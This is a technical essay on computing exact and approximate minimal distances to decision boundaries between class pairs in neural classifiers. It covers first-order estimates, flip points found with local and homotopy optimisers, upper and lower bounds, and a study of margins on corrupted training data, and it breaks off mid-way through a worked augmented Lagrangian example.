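# Computing exact minimal margins between pairs of classes in neural classifiers, and what it costs at scale

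## The margin between two classes and what it means to compute it exactly

A neural classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. For an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used as a benchmark, x consists of 784 brightness values, one per pixel, and the network produces ten logits, one per digit. Many networks finish with softmax, a function that turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax preserves the order of the logits and keeps equal logits equal, so it does not change the boundaries between classes.

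A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions according to the class it predicts. The decision boundary is the surface between these regions, where at least two classes tie for the highest logit. The margin of an input is its distance from this boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that makes another class tie with the predicted one. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers from the 1990s, made the idea famous because training one means finding the boundary with the widest margin to the training data. Interest in the margins of neural networks grew after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify an image. Such altered images are called adversarial examples, and papers about them usually call the margin the minimum adversarial distortion.

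People who test networks for robustness want margins because a network that survives one attack may fail against a stronger one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that several defences against adversarial examples looked successful until someone wrote a better attack. If a margin is proven, no attack can find an adversarial example closer than that distance. Other researchers use margins to study generalisation, meaning performance on data the network has not seen. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, estimated how far training images lie from the boundary and used the distribution of those distances to predict how far test accuracy would fall short of training accuracy. Margins also help to explain single predictions. Yousefzadeh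 and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, imagine a bond court judge learning what change in an arrestee's features would have switched the recommendation from release to detain. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) applies the same computation to audits of models already in use.

### The pairwise problem

Fix an input x, let i be its predicted class and let j be one rival. The pairwise margin between i and j is the solution of a constrained minimisation:

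minimise ‖x' − x‖ over x', subject to f_i(x') = f_j(x') and x' being a valid input.

Here f_i(x') is the logit of class i at x', and x' is a tie point if its logits for i and j are equal. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the problem as finding the smallest displacement that produces a tie, without requiring the displaced input to be valid. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) adds that requirement. If the pixels of the training images run from 0 to 1, for example, the search must stay in that range, because a pixel of −0.3 doesn't correspond to any picture. This constraint can only remove candidate tie points, so it can lengthen a margin but not shorten it.

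The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Three norms are common. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The same change can have very different sizes in different norms. If every pixel of an MNIST image shifts by 0.1, the change measures 0.1 in l-infinity, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1, whereas a single pixel going from black to white measures 1 in all three. A margin is therefore incomplete without its norm, and margins in different norms are not comparable.

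The margin of x is the smallest of its pairwise margins, so with ten classes there are nine problems to solve for every input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give the example of a handwritten 8 that their network classified as a 3 with a softmax score of 98%. Of the nine distances they computed, the largest is 2.16 (to class 4) and the two smallest are 0.56 (to class 5) and 0.16 (to class 8, the correct digit). The full list is more informative than its minimum, which is one reason to solve the pairwise problems separately even when the minimum would be enough.

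The search over all rival classes can also be posed as a single problem. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, ask for the smallest valid change that makes the highest rival logit at least equal to the original class's logit. This gives the same answer as solving for each rival separately and taking the smallest result, but the choice of rival becomes part of the optimisation.

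The logits of classes i and j could in principle tie without the prediction changing, if the logit of i fell to meet that of j at a single point and then rose again. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary note this possibility and judge it extremely unlikely in practice.

Some papers also use "margin" for the difference f_i(x) − f_j(x) between two logits. This logit gap can be computed with one evaluation of the network, but it is not a distance. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the gap ten times larger without changing any prediction or any distance to the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues warn that the logit gap and the distance to the boundary are very different despite their similar names. Mouton complains that authors use the term interchangeably for logit gaps, distances in input space and distances between the activations of a hidden layer.

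### Linear classifiers and the first-order estimate

For a linear classifier the pairwise problem has a solution on paper. Suppose f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, so that each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The logit gap g(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) is then linear too, with weights w = w_i − w_j. A change δ to the input turns the gap into g(x) + w · δ, and reaching a tie means choosing δ so that w · δ = −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · δ is never larger in size than ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖. Any δ that produces a tie therefore has length at least g(x)/‖w‖. The change δ = −g(x) w/‖w‖², which meets the boundary at a right angle, has exactly this length. In the l2 norm, then,

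pairwise margin = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the geometric picture for many classes. The region where class i wins is a polyhedron, each rival contributes at most one flat face, and the margin is the distance to the nearest face. That face need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. A rival whose logit trails by 1, with a weight difference of length 0.1, is at distance 10, while a rival whose logit trails by 5, with a weight difference of length 10, is at distance 0.5. Jiang and colleagues considered only the runner-up class for all their networks, and Elsayed and colleagues did the same for ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs. This saves time but can miss the nearest face.

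For other norms, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes the dual norm of the weight difference. This is the l1 norm for l-infinity distance and the largest absolute entry for l1 distance. The formula ignores limits on valid inputs. Croce and Hein note that when each feature is bounded, computing the nearest point on a flat boundary takes about as long as sorting the features.

A neural network is not linear, but near any given input a linear function approximates it. Replacing the weight difference in the formula by the gradient of the logit gap at x, which says how fast the gap changes as each feature changes, gives the first-order estimate:

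(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖.

This estimate needs only one evaluation of the network and its gradients. Elsayed and colleagues, who regard the true distance as intractable for deep networks, built it into a training objective, and Jiang and colleagues used it to compute their distances. However, the gradient describes the network only at x. Most networks in this field are piecewise linear because they use ReLUs, units that compute max(0, z). The estimate is correct if a single linear piece covers the whole ball around x whose radius is the estimated distance. Otherwise it can be too large or too small. It was mostly too small on the network that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) tested in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*.

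DeepFool applies the formula iteratively, stepping to the nearest boundary of the linear approximation and recomputing the approximation there until the prediction changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then enlarge the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. They note that the procedure is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest change.

### When a third class is on top

The condition f_i(x') = f_j(x') involves two classes only, and at a tie point between them a third class may have a higher logit than either. Take two input features and three classes with

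f_1(x) = 2, f_2(x) = x_1, f_3(x) = 1 + 2x_1 + 2x_2.

At x = (0, 0) the logits are 2, 0 and 1, so the classifier predicts class 1. Classes 1 and 2 tie wherever x_1 = 2, and the nearest such point is (2, 0), at l2 distance 2. But f_3 is 5 there, so the classifier predicts class 3 at (2, 0) and everywhere close to it. Moving from the origin to that point therefore doesn't switch the prediction from class 1 to class 2.

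One can require that no third class has a higher logit at the tie. On the line x_1 = 2, this means 5 + 2x_2 ≤ 2, or x_2 ≤ −1.5, so the nearest tie between classes 1 and 2 is now (2, −1.5), at distance 2.5. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary include this requirement in both of their 2019 papers, but the flip-point paper writes it as a strict inequality. Read literally, that excludes (2, −1.5), where all three logits equal 2, so ties can get arbitrarily close to distance 2.5 but not reach it. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) includes the requirement in its definition of the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Mouton leave it out.

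The pairwise margin depends on this choice (it is 2 or 2.5 in the example), but the margin, which is the minimum over rival classes, does not. Classes 1 and 3 tie on the line x_1 + x_2 = 0.5, whose nearest point is (0.25, 0.25), at distance 0.354. Class 2 has a logit of only 0.25 there, so the tie satisfies the requirement and the margin is 0.354 in either version.

This holds in general. Let t be the nearest tie point to x across all the pairwise problems, solved without the requirement that no third class be on top, and let i be the predicted class and j the rival it ties with at t. Suppose a third class k had a higher logit than i at t. Since i is ahead of k at x and logits vary continuously with the input, i and k would tie somewhere on the straight segment from x to t, strictly before t. That tie would be closer to x than t is, which contradicts the choice of t. So no third class is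 on top at t, and t satisfies the requirement. The requirement only removes candidates, so no closer solution exists with it, and t solves that version too.

The argument assumes that the logits are continuous, which is true for all common networks, and that every point on the segment from x to t is a valid input. The second assumption holds when validity means that each feature stays between a lower and an upper limit. It fails for tabular data with yes/no features, because values between yes and no have no meaning, and for such data the requirement may change the margin as well.

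Anyone who wants only the margin can drop the requirement and solve simpler problems, provided that the optimiser finds the nearest tie each time. If it does not, and a third class scores highest at the returned point, a closer tie must lie on the segment from the input to that point, and a search along the segment will find it. Croce and Hein use the same continuity argument to shorten their final answers.

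### A network with one ReLU

The difficulty of the pairwise problem for networks already appears with a single input feature, two classes and one ReLU. Let

f_1(x) = 1 − 0.5x, f_2(x) = 3·max(0, −x − 0.5),

so that the logit gap is g(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 3·max(0, −x − 0.5). At the input x = 0 the gap is 1 and the prediction is class 1. To the right of −0.5 the ReLU outputs zero, the gap is 1 − 0.5x, and the classes tie at x = 2. To the left of −0.5 the ReLU is active, the gap is 2.5 + 2.5x, and the classes tie at x = −1. The margin is therefore 1.

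A method that follows the gradient from x = 0 moves away from the nearest boundary point. The gap falls by 0.5 per unit as x increases, so the optimiser moves right and stops at x = 2. To the left, the gap first rises to 1.25 at x = −0.5, then falls five times as steeply and reaches zero at x = −1. The first-order estimate (1/0.5) and DeepFool's first step both give 2 as well. All three overestimate the margin by a factor of two. Their agreement is not evidence that they are right, because they all start from the same local information, which describes the network exactly to the right of x = 0 but does not include the steeper drop to the left.

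The correct answer also depends on the validity condition. If x could not be negative, the tie at −1 would be excluded and the answer would be 2.

We can solve the example by treating the two states of the ReLU as separate cases, finding the nearest tie in each, and keeping the closer one. MIPVerify, a program by Tjeng and colleagues, does this by integer programming. A network with m ReLUs that could be in either state has up to 2^m such cases, which is why finding the exact margin can take so much computation.

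The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared a strong gradient-based attack with proven minima on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. In the worst cases they examined, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and ended in a worse local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent did not help significantly.

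### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the word "exact"

Any valid tie point, however it was found, proves that the margin is at most the distance from x to that point, so attacks and local optimisers give upper bounds. In the one-ReLU example, the tie at x = 2 shows that the margin is at most 2, a valid but not very useful bound. Croce and Hein report that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the margin, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

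A lower bound on the margin means that no point within some radius is a tie. Finding individual points cannot establish this, so one has to bound the logits over the whole region. The Fast-Lin algorithm, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), computes a lower bound on the predicted class's logit and an upper bound on the rival's over all inputs within a radius, then searches for the largest radius at which the lower bound is still above the upper bound. In the one-ReLU example, take all inputs between −r and r, with r above 0.5. The lowest value of f_1 is 1 − 0.5r, at the right end, and the highest value of f_2 is 3(r − 0.5), at the left end. The lowest f_1 exceeds the highest f_2 as long as r is below about 0.714, so the margin is at least 0.714.

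The bound falls short of 1 because it combines the worst case for f_1 at one end of the interval with the worst case for f_2 at the other, and no single input is at both ends. Bounding the gap g directly, which the Fast-Lin paper also recommends, removes this slack. For radii of 0.75 and above, the smallest gap on the interval is 2.5 − 2.5r, at the left end, which stays positive until r reaches 1. The tie at −1 gives an upper bound of 1, so the margin is exactly 1.

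With multiple classes, a lower bound on the margin takes more work than an upper bound, because a tie with any one rival gives an upper bound, while a lower bound needs a proof against all nine. But a known tie can reduce that work. In the three-class example, once a tie at distance 0.354 is known, proving that class 2 has no tie within 0.354 rules out class 2 without computing the exact distance to its nearest tie.

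Some methods estimate a lower bound rather than prove one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduces one such estimate, the CLEVER score, and compares it on ImageNet networks with the distortions that attacks achieved. On most images the score was slightly smaller than the attack's distortion, as a lower bound should be. An older estimator in the same comparison often gave values well above the attack distortions, so those values could not be true lower bounds.

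Papers use "exact" for at least three kinds of result. The strongest is a certified margin, which consists of an input where the two classes tie and a proof that no closer tie exists, up to a stated tolerance. This requires a complete verifier, which Tjeng and colleagues describe as accounting for everything the network can output, with no approximation, and so reaching a definite answer given enough time. An incomplete verifier uses an easier approximation and must leave some questions open. A complete verifier also leaves questions open if it runs out of time.

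"Exact" can also describe the point rather than the distance. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compute exact points on the decision boundary, where the two outputs are equal, but they write that their problem is non-convex and that they cannot be sure of having found the closest such point. Their method finds a local solution, a boundary point that the optimiser could not bring closer by small steps, such as x = 2 in the one-ReLU example. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, call this approach the most precise available and prefer it to estimates because it finds actual boundary points and so reflects the network's non-linearity. These are fair reasons to prefer it, but they do not guarantee that the distance is minimal.

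The remaining kind is an interval. A verifier that can only answer yes or no to the question "is there an adversarial example within distance δ?" can still give a distance if it is queried repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues start with a floor of zero and a ceiling equal to the distance of an adversarial example found by an attack. They query a value in between, lower the ceiling on a yes, raise the floor on a no, and stop when the two are within 10^-3 of each other. In the one-ReLU example, suppose the ceiling starts at 2 and each query halves the interval. The first query (within 1?) finds the tie at −1 and lowers the ceiling to 1. Every later query returns no, and after eleven queries in total the floor is above 0.999. If every query finishes, the result is as good as a certified margin. When one timed out, Carlini and colleagues kept the last ceiling, which is only an upper bound.

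Tolerances need the same care, because the same number can refer to different quantities. Carlini and colleagues use a tolerance of 10^-3 on distance. Theunissen and colleagues use 10^-3 for the logit gap, accepting a point as a tie if the two logits differ by no more than that. The error in distance this allows depends on how steep the gap is. In the one-ReLU network, it is 0.002 around the tie at 2 and 0.0004 around the tie at −1. Scaling all the logits changes the gap but not the boundary, so the same logit tolerance can be strict for one network and loose for another.

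## Flip points: finding the nearest tie with a local optimiser

Elsayed et al. and Jiang et al. used the first-order estimate because they considered the true distance to the boundary intractable for deep networks. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary instead wrote the pairwise problem as an ordinary constrained minimisation and used standard optimisation software to find a tie point, often in under a second. They call any tie point a flip point, and the one nearest to an input its closest flip point.

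### The formulation and the starting point

For an input x with predicted class i and a rival j, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary solve the pairwise problem in the version that lets no third class score higher, with softmax outputs z in place of logits:

minimise ‖x' − x‖, subject to z_i(x') = z_j(x') and z_k(x') ≤ z_i(x') for every other class k,

where the norm is l2. With ten classes this means one equation and eight inequalities. With two classes the softmax outputs add up to one, so the constraint shrinks to z_1(x') = ½.

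Some data need further constraints. Adult Income, one of their datasets, describes people by features such as age, education and marital status and labels them by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. On this dataset, the search must keep exactly one marital status active, exactly one occupation, and so on. For images, they checked each flip point against the pixel limits afterwards and found no violations.

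Where a local optimiser starts affects where it stops. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary start at x itself, which they call a good starting point. The distance from x is zero there, x is a valid input, and class i already scores higher than every third class, so the only condition x violates is the tie. A solver that starts at x and moves only as far as the tie requires will tend to stop at a nearby boundary point, whereas one that starts at a random input would first have to move back towards x.

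x has a drawback too, because softmax flattens out when the network is confident. With two classes and a logit gap g, the score is z_1 = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and its slope with respect to g is z_1(1 − z_1). This slope is 0.25 at a tie but only 0.0099 at a score of 99%. Scores like that are common: on a breast cancer dataset, their network's average score was above 99% for wrong predictions as well as right ones. A linear step from 99% towards the tie would try to lower the gap by 49.5, when 4.6 is enough, and would land far beyond the boundary. Asking for equal logits instead of equal softmax scores removes this problem and leaves the boundary where it was. But the hidden units of a network can flatten out in the same way, and for that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary designed an algorithm of their own.

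### The homotopy algorithm

A homotopy method solves an easier version of a hard problem, then transforms it into the hard one in stages, using the solution from each stage to start the next. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation*, give two reasons for using one to find flip points. Gradients can vanish or explode in a deep network, and it can be difficult to find any point that satisfies the constraints.

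The method relies on the network's activation function. Every hidden unit computes erf(c/σ), where c is the weighted sum arriving at the unit and erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. All units in a layer share one value of σ, which training adjusts. A small σ makes the unit act almost like a switch, and a large σ makes it nearly linear. The altered network differs from the real one only in its σ values and in the biases of the last layer, the constants added to the logits.

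1. Pass x through the network and reset σ layer by layer, so that no unit is too steep at x and none sits on the flat part of its curve.
2. Change the last-layer biases by the smallest amount that makes classes i and j tie at x with no other class above them. x is now a tie point of the altered network, at distance zero.
3. Move the σ values and the biases a fraction 1/η of the way back to their real values. Solve the constrained problem for this intermediate network, starting from the previous answer but still measuring distance from x.
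4. Repeat step 3 until, after η rounds, the network is the real one. The last answer is the flip point.

In step 1, the new σ is the larger of 2/√π (about 1.13), which caps the slope of every unit at 1, and the largest |c| in the layer divided by a constant γ. The constant γ is chosen so that the slope of the erf curve at γ is at least τ. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used τ from 10^-5 to 10^-9, which put γ between 3.4 and 4.6. If a layer would need a very large σ, the algorithm sets σ separately for each unit.

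Step 2 is easy. With two classes, the smallest change subtracts half the gap from the winning class's bias and adds it to the losing class's. With more classes, finding the smallest change is a small convex problem that standard software can solve.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary got their best results with η between 1 and 10. Setting η to 1 means running the solver directly on the real network from x, so the homotopy only has an effect when η is at least 2.

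The method relies on small changes to the network moving the nearest tie only a little, so that each solve starts close to its answer. This fails when the nearest tie jumps, and no step of the algorithm checks for that. The one-ReLU network from the previous section has a logit gap of 1 at x = 0 and ties at −1 and 2. Suppose we shift its biases so that x = 0 is a tie and restore them in four equal stages. The right-hand tie then moves through 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, while the left-hand tie moves through −0.7, −0.8, −0.9 and −1. The right-hand tie is nearer in the first stage and the left-hand tie is nearer from then on, but a solver that starts from 0.5 follows the right-hand tie to 2, twice the true margin. The example tests only the bias half of the method, because a ReLU has no σ to adjust, and softer activations might have led to a different tie.

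### Wavelet inputs and running times

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's image networks are fully connected, with 12 hidden layers, and take wavelet coefficients as input instead of pixels. These coefficients record averages and differences of brightness at several scales. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary applied a pivoted QR factorisation to the coefficients of the training set, which orders them by how much each one adds to those before it, and kept the highest-ranked. For MNIST they kept 100, in place of 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they used only the ships and planes, and in one of the two papers they kept 200 of 4,096 coefficients.

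| Data | Input features | Hidden layer widths, first to last | Test accuracy | Time per point (2017 MacBook) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 100 | 500 to 100 | 97.6% and 98.0% (two networks) | under 1 second |
| CIFAR-10, ships and planes | 2,304 | 400 to 100 | 84.2% | under 1 second |
| CIFAR-10, ships and planes | 200 | 700 to 40 | 84.05% | no figure in seconds |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 40 to 5 | 94.7% | under 1 second |
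| Adult Income | 107 | 100 to 20 | 86.1% | about 5 seconds |

The CIFAR-10 time is for the network that took all 2,304 coefficients. For the 200-coefficient network, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report only that finding a flip point takes about as much computation as an ordinary attack, so the timings don't show how much the reduction saved. Some of the saving can be worked out. With the same hidden layers, going from 784 inputs to 100 removes 342,000 of the MNIST network's roughly 1.5 million weights, which cuts the arithmetic per evaluation by about a fifth. Having fewer unknowns in the search probably saves more, since there are 100 instead of 784 and some solvers use a matrix with a row and a column for each.

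Each optimiser step takes little compute. Yousefzadeh's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods* (2019), notes that a step needs the derivative of the outputs with respect to the input, which takes slightly less compute than differentiating the training loss with respect to the first layer's weights for a single example. Training, by comparison, requires derivatives for every layer and for thousands or millions of examples. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* reports a few milliseconds per flip point on a credit-risk network with 20 inputs and five layers.

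The reduction does not distort the margin of the network that uses it. The discarded coefficients do not affect the output, so changing them could only add to the distance. The standard Haar wavelet transform that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used for MNIST also preserves Euclidean length, so the distance between two lists of coefficients equals the distance between the two images, ignoring limits on pixel values. The match may be looser for CIFAR-10, because the transform turned 3,072 pixel values into 4,096 coefficients. But a network trained on 200 coefficients is a different classifier from one trained on pixels, and it has different margins. It may also be less accurate: 84% is low for telling ships from planes, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary say that using more coefficients, or adding flip points to the training data, would bring it near 95%.

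### How wrong the first-order estimate was

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested the first-order estimate against computed flip points on the 200-coefficient network. For images less than 0.01 from the boundary, the estimate was too small by a factor of about 2. For images farther away, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more. These factors are relative to the flip-point distance, so if the solver missed a nearer tie for an image, the factor for that image is exaggerated.

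A second experiment helps separate errors in the estimate's length from errors in its direction. It kept the direction of the gradient but ignored the estimated length, and searched along the line until the two classes tied. This one-variable search takes very little compute. The distance it found was on average 1.06 times the distance to the flip point, so the gradient's direction was usually workable and most of the error was in the estimated length. The estimate falls short when the gap drops steeply at x and more slowly further on. For 7% of the data, though, the line left the range of valid images before it met the boundary, and the search returned nothing usable.

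Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the angle between the gradient's direction and the direction to the flip point was often large, and that it tended to grow with distance from the boundary. This is compatible with the ratio of 1.06. On a flat boundary, a line at an angle θ to the shortest path meets the boundary at 1/cos θ times the shortest distance, so a path 6% longer corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. That difference matters less to someone who only wants the distance than to someone who wants to know which features to change.

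The factors of 2 and 20 come from one network with two classes, and they would not carry over to another network, or even to the same network written differently. Switching from logits to softmax scores changes the first-order estimate but does not move the boundary. For two classes and a score of 99%, the softmax estimate is almost 11 times the logit estimate. The line search avoids this problem because it depends only on where the prediction changes. Repeating the linear step, as DeepFool does, is another fix that takes little compute.

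### An attack with a fixed distance limit

*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, distinguishes minimum-norm attacks from fixed-budget attacks. Minimum-norm attacks look for the closest adversarial example. Fixed-budget attacks accept any change up to a set size and use it to make the network as confident as possible in a wrong class. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared their flip points with a fixed-budget attack that had an l2 limit of 0.5. For one image, the attack returned an adversarial example at distance 0.494, while the flip point was at 0.178.

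The attack worked as designed, since moving farther usually increases confidence and nothing required it to stop early. But its result is a poor measure of the margin. The straight line from the image to that result crossed the boundary at a distance much less than 0.494 and was only 12.7 degrees from the direction to the flip point. If the boundary were flat there, the line would cross it at about 0.182. A few bisection steps along the line would therefore have removed most of the excess distance.

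A fixed limit can also be too small. Another image had its flip point at a distance of 2.14, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary note that an attack limited to 0.5 would find nothing. They also say that the attack's problem has no solution, which is probably true, but a local solution at 2.14 doesn't rule out a tie within 0.5.

The choice of limit also affects comparisons between networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the l2 limit from the one used in a standard CIFAR-10 robustness ranking, and 17 of the defended networks moved by at least five places.

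### Are these the nearest ties?

You can check that a flip point lies on the boundary by evaluating the network there and comparing two outputs, but no such check shows that it is the nearest tie. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concede that they can't be sure of this because the problem is non-convex. They are confident that they usually found the nearest tie, mainly because different solvers agreed.

They solved the same problems with their own homotopy algorithm and three packages: NLopt, a free library of many optimisation methods; IPOPT, an open-source interior-point solver; and MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox. An interior-point solver replaces hard limits with a penalty that grows steeply as the search approaches them, then weakens the penalty in stages. On the ship and plane images, the algorithms almost always converged to the same point. For fewer than 5% of images, the interior-point methods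 found a closer point.

Agreement between the solvers is limited evidence, because solvers that share a starting point and gradients can converge to the same wrong tie, as in the one-ReLU example. The packages also include some global optimisers, which search beyond the nearest local minimum. This strengthens the evidence somewhat, but no practical search covers a 200-dimensional space. On the images where the interior-point methods found closer ties, the other solvers had stopped at ties that were not minimal.

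The thesis contains a harder test, on Adult Income, where some features are discrete. Yousefzadeh took 1,000 random test points and divided the distance that the other solvers found by the distance that the homotopy algorithm found. The ratio was very close to 1 for nearly 60% of the points. For most of the rest, the homotopy algorithm found a closer tie, with ratios as high as 7. The other solvers found no tie at all for 1.4% of the points. The homotopy algorithm always found one, but it took 8.98 seconds per point on average, against 0.33 for the others. In a few cases another solver found a tie up to 5% closer, so the homotopy answers are not all minimal. On data like these, the choice of solver can change the computed margin by a factor of several.

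Pooling solvers and keeping the shortest distance is still a sensible policy. Different attacks, and even different settings of one attack, can return different distances for the same image, so Scionis and colleagues systematically pool minimum-norm attacks and measure each one against the best result from the whole pool, which they call a frontier. But the shortest distance in the pool is only an upper bound. Measuring the remaining gap requires a proven minimum, which Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did not have. Carlini and colleagues had proven minimum distances for a much smaller network, and in one case these were 21% to 47% better than the distances found by a strong iterative attack.

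The activation function makes such a comparison difficult here. The error function (erf) is smooth, which suits a gradient-based solver, but exact verifiers such as MIPVerify depend on the linear pieces of ReLU networks, which erf networks lack.

In the flip-point paper, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary instead defend the points as useful. They trained a network on only the 9,463 MNIST images that lay within 0.75 of a flip point, and it reached 97.9% accuracy on the test set. Random subsets of the same size gave 96.2% on average, and the images farthest from their flip points gave 90.6%. This is good evidence that the distances put the images in roughly the right order. It doesn't show that the distances themselves are accurate, because making them all 20% too long would leave the order unchanged.

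The small number of inputs probably helped as well. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary say that using fewer wavelet coefficients makes the solver more likely to find the global solution or one close to it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, did without this reduction and ran IPOPT on the full pixel inputs of CIFAR-10 for ResNet-type networks, a standard design for image classification. For each of 100 test images, they looked for the nearest point where the prediction changes to any wrong class. They describe an exact solution for deep networks as infeasible and their own distances as empirical upper bounds.

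They also searched for boundary points in directions at right angles to those already found, and the distance grew only slowly over the first 50 directions. If that holds generally, a solver that ends at the wrong tie may find one only slightly farther away than the nearest. That would explain why Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found large angles but only 6% extra distance on the same network. It would not explain the factors of up to 7 on Adult Income, where the discrete features break the space into separate pieces.

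The same problem has a provably minimal answer if we measure distance in the last hidden layer instead of the input. The logits are linear functions of the values in that layer, so the constraints are linear, the problem is convex, and any local solution is global. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) solves it for a Swin Transformer, a large image classifier, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A matrix factorisation reduces the 1,536 values in the last hidden layer to 1,000, and each pairwise problem then takes about 50 milliseconds on a GPU. The formula for linear classifiers would give the margin between two classes directly, but the solver also ensures that no third class scores higher at the tie. Under that requirement, some pairs of classes may share no boundary, and their pairwise problem then has no solution. The distances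 are exact, but they measure changes to the network's internal features. There may be no image that produces the features at the tie point, and a short distance in the last hidden layer can correspond to a long one in pixels.

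## Millions of margin problems: a study of clean and corrupted training data

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary examined a handful of networks. Theunissen and colleagues, working mainly at North-West University in South Africa, had a statistical question, so they solved nearly the same minimisation for 99 networks trained on MNIST and 99 trained on CIFAR-10. Researchers who use margins to predict generalisation usually average them over the training set, and Theunissen and colleagues asked whether individual training samples follow that average. This meant comparing groups of samples within the same network. An approximate margin might create or hide a difference between groups, so they used the most precise method they knew. Mouton, one of the three, extends the study in a thesis chapter.

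### Networks trained on spoiled data

Theunissen and colleagues corrupted part of the training data in two ways. Label corruption gives an image a random wrong label, so a picture of a 4 might be labelled 7. This represents labelling mistakes and overlapping classes. Gaussian input corruption keeps the label but replaces the image with noise, drawing each pixel from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the original image's pixels. This represents inputs unlike anything else in the data.

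The MNIST networks have one hidden layer of between 100 and 10,000 ReLUs. The CIFAR-10 networks handle all ten classes this time and have four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. A width parameter from 10 to 64 sets their size. For each dataset, Theunissen and colleagues used 11 network sizes with three random initialisations each. They trained every combination three times: on clean data, on data with some wrong labels and on data with some noise images. They corrupted 20% of the MNIST training set but only 10% of CIFAR-10, because fitting 20% there would have required much larger networks.

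All the networks were trained until they fitted almost all the training samples, including the corrupted ones, and the highest training error was 5.7%. Mouton explains that the researchers left out early stopping, weight decay and tuning of individual networks so that only size would vary within a set. They measured margins only for training samples that the network classified according to their labels. For a 4 labelled 7, the margin is therefore the distance to the nearest point that the network no longer classifies as 7.

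### The outer loop: a multiplier and a penalty

The margin problem is the flip-point problem without the condition on third classes. For each image, Theunissen and colleagues solved it against each of the nine other classes and kept the shortest distance. They minimised the squared distance, which has the same solution as the distance and a simpler gradient, 2(x' − x). The gradient of the unsquared distance is undefined at x' = x, an obvious place to start the search.

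Mouton tried several methods from NLopt, the optimisation library that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used. The best was an augmented Lagrangian method with an inner optimiser called CCSAQ. The augmented Lagrangian method drops the requirement of a tie and charges for missing it. Writing h(x') for the logit gap f_i(x') − f_j(x'), the new objective is

L(x') = ‖x' − x‖² + λ h(x') + (ρ/2) h(x')².

The last term penalizes any remaining gap with strength ρ, and λ is a number called the multiplier. NLopt re-implements the algorithm described in *Improving ultimate convergence of an Augmented Lagrangian method* (Birgin and Martínez, 2007). With the paper's default settings, the algorithm runs as follows.

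1. Hold λ and ρ fixed and minimise L over the valid inputs.
2. Add ρ times the remaining gap to λ.
3. From the second round on, multiply ρ by 10 if the gap is still more than half of what it was a round earlier.
4. Repeat until the gap is within the tolerance, which is 0.001 in this study.

A linear case with two features shows the loop at work. Let f_1(x) = 4 and f_2(x) = 2x_1 + 2x_2, and start from x = (0, 0), where class 1 leads by 4. The formula for linear classifiers puts the nearest tie at (1, 1), at distance √2, or about 1.4142. Set λ = 0 and ρ = 1. The two features play the same role, so the minimiser of L has the form (s, s), the gap there is 4 − 4s, and

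L = 2s² + λ(4 − 4s) + ½(4 − 4s)².

The derivative is zero at s = (4 + λ)/5. The first round gives s = 0.8 and leaves a gap of 0.8, so λ becomes 0.8. The second gives s = 0.96 and a gap of 0.16, so λ becomes 0.96.

| Round | λ | s | Remaining gap | Distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1314 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.3576 |
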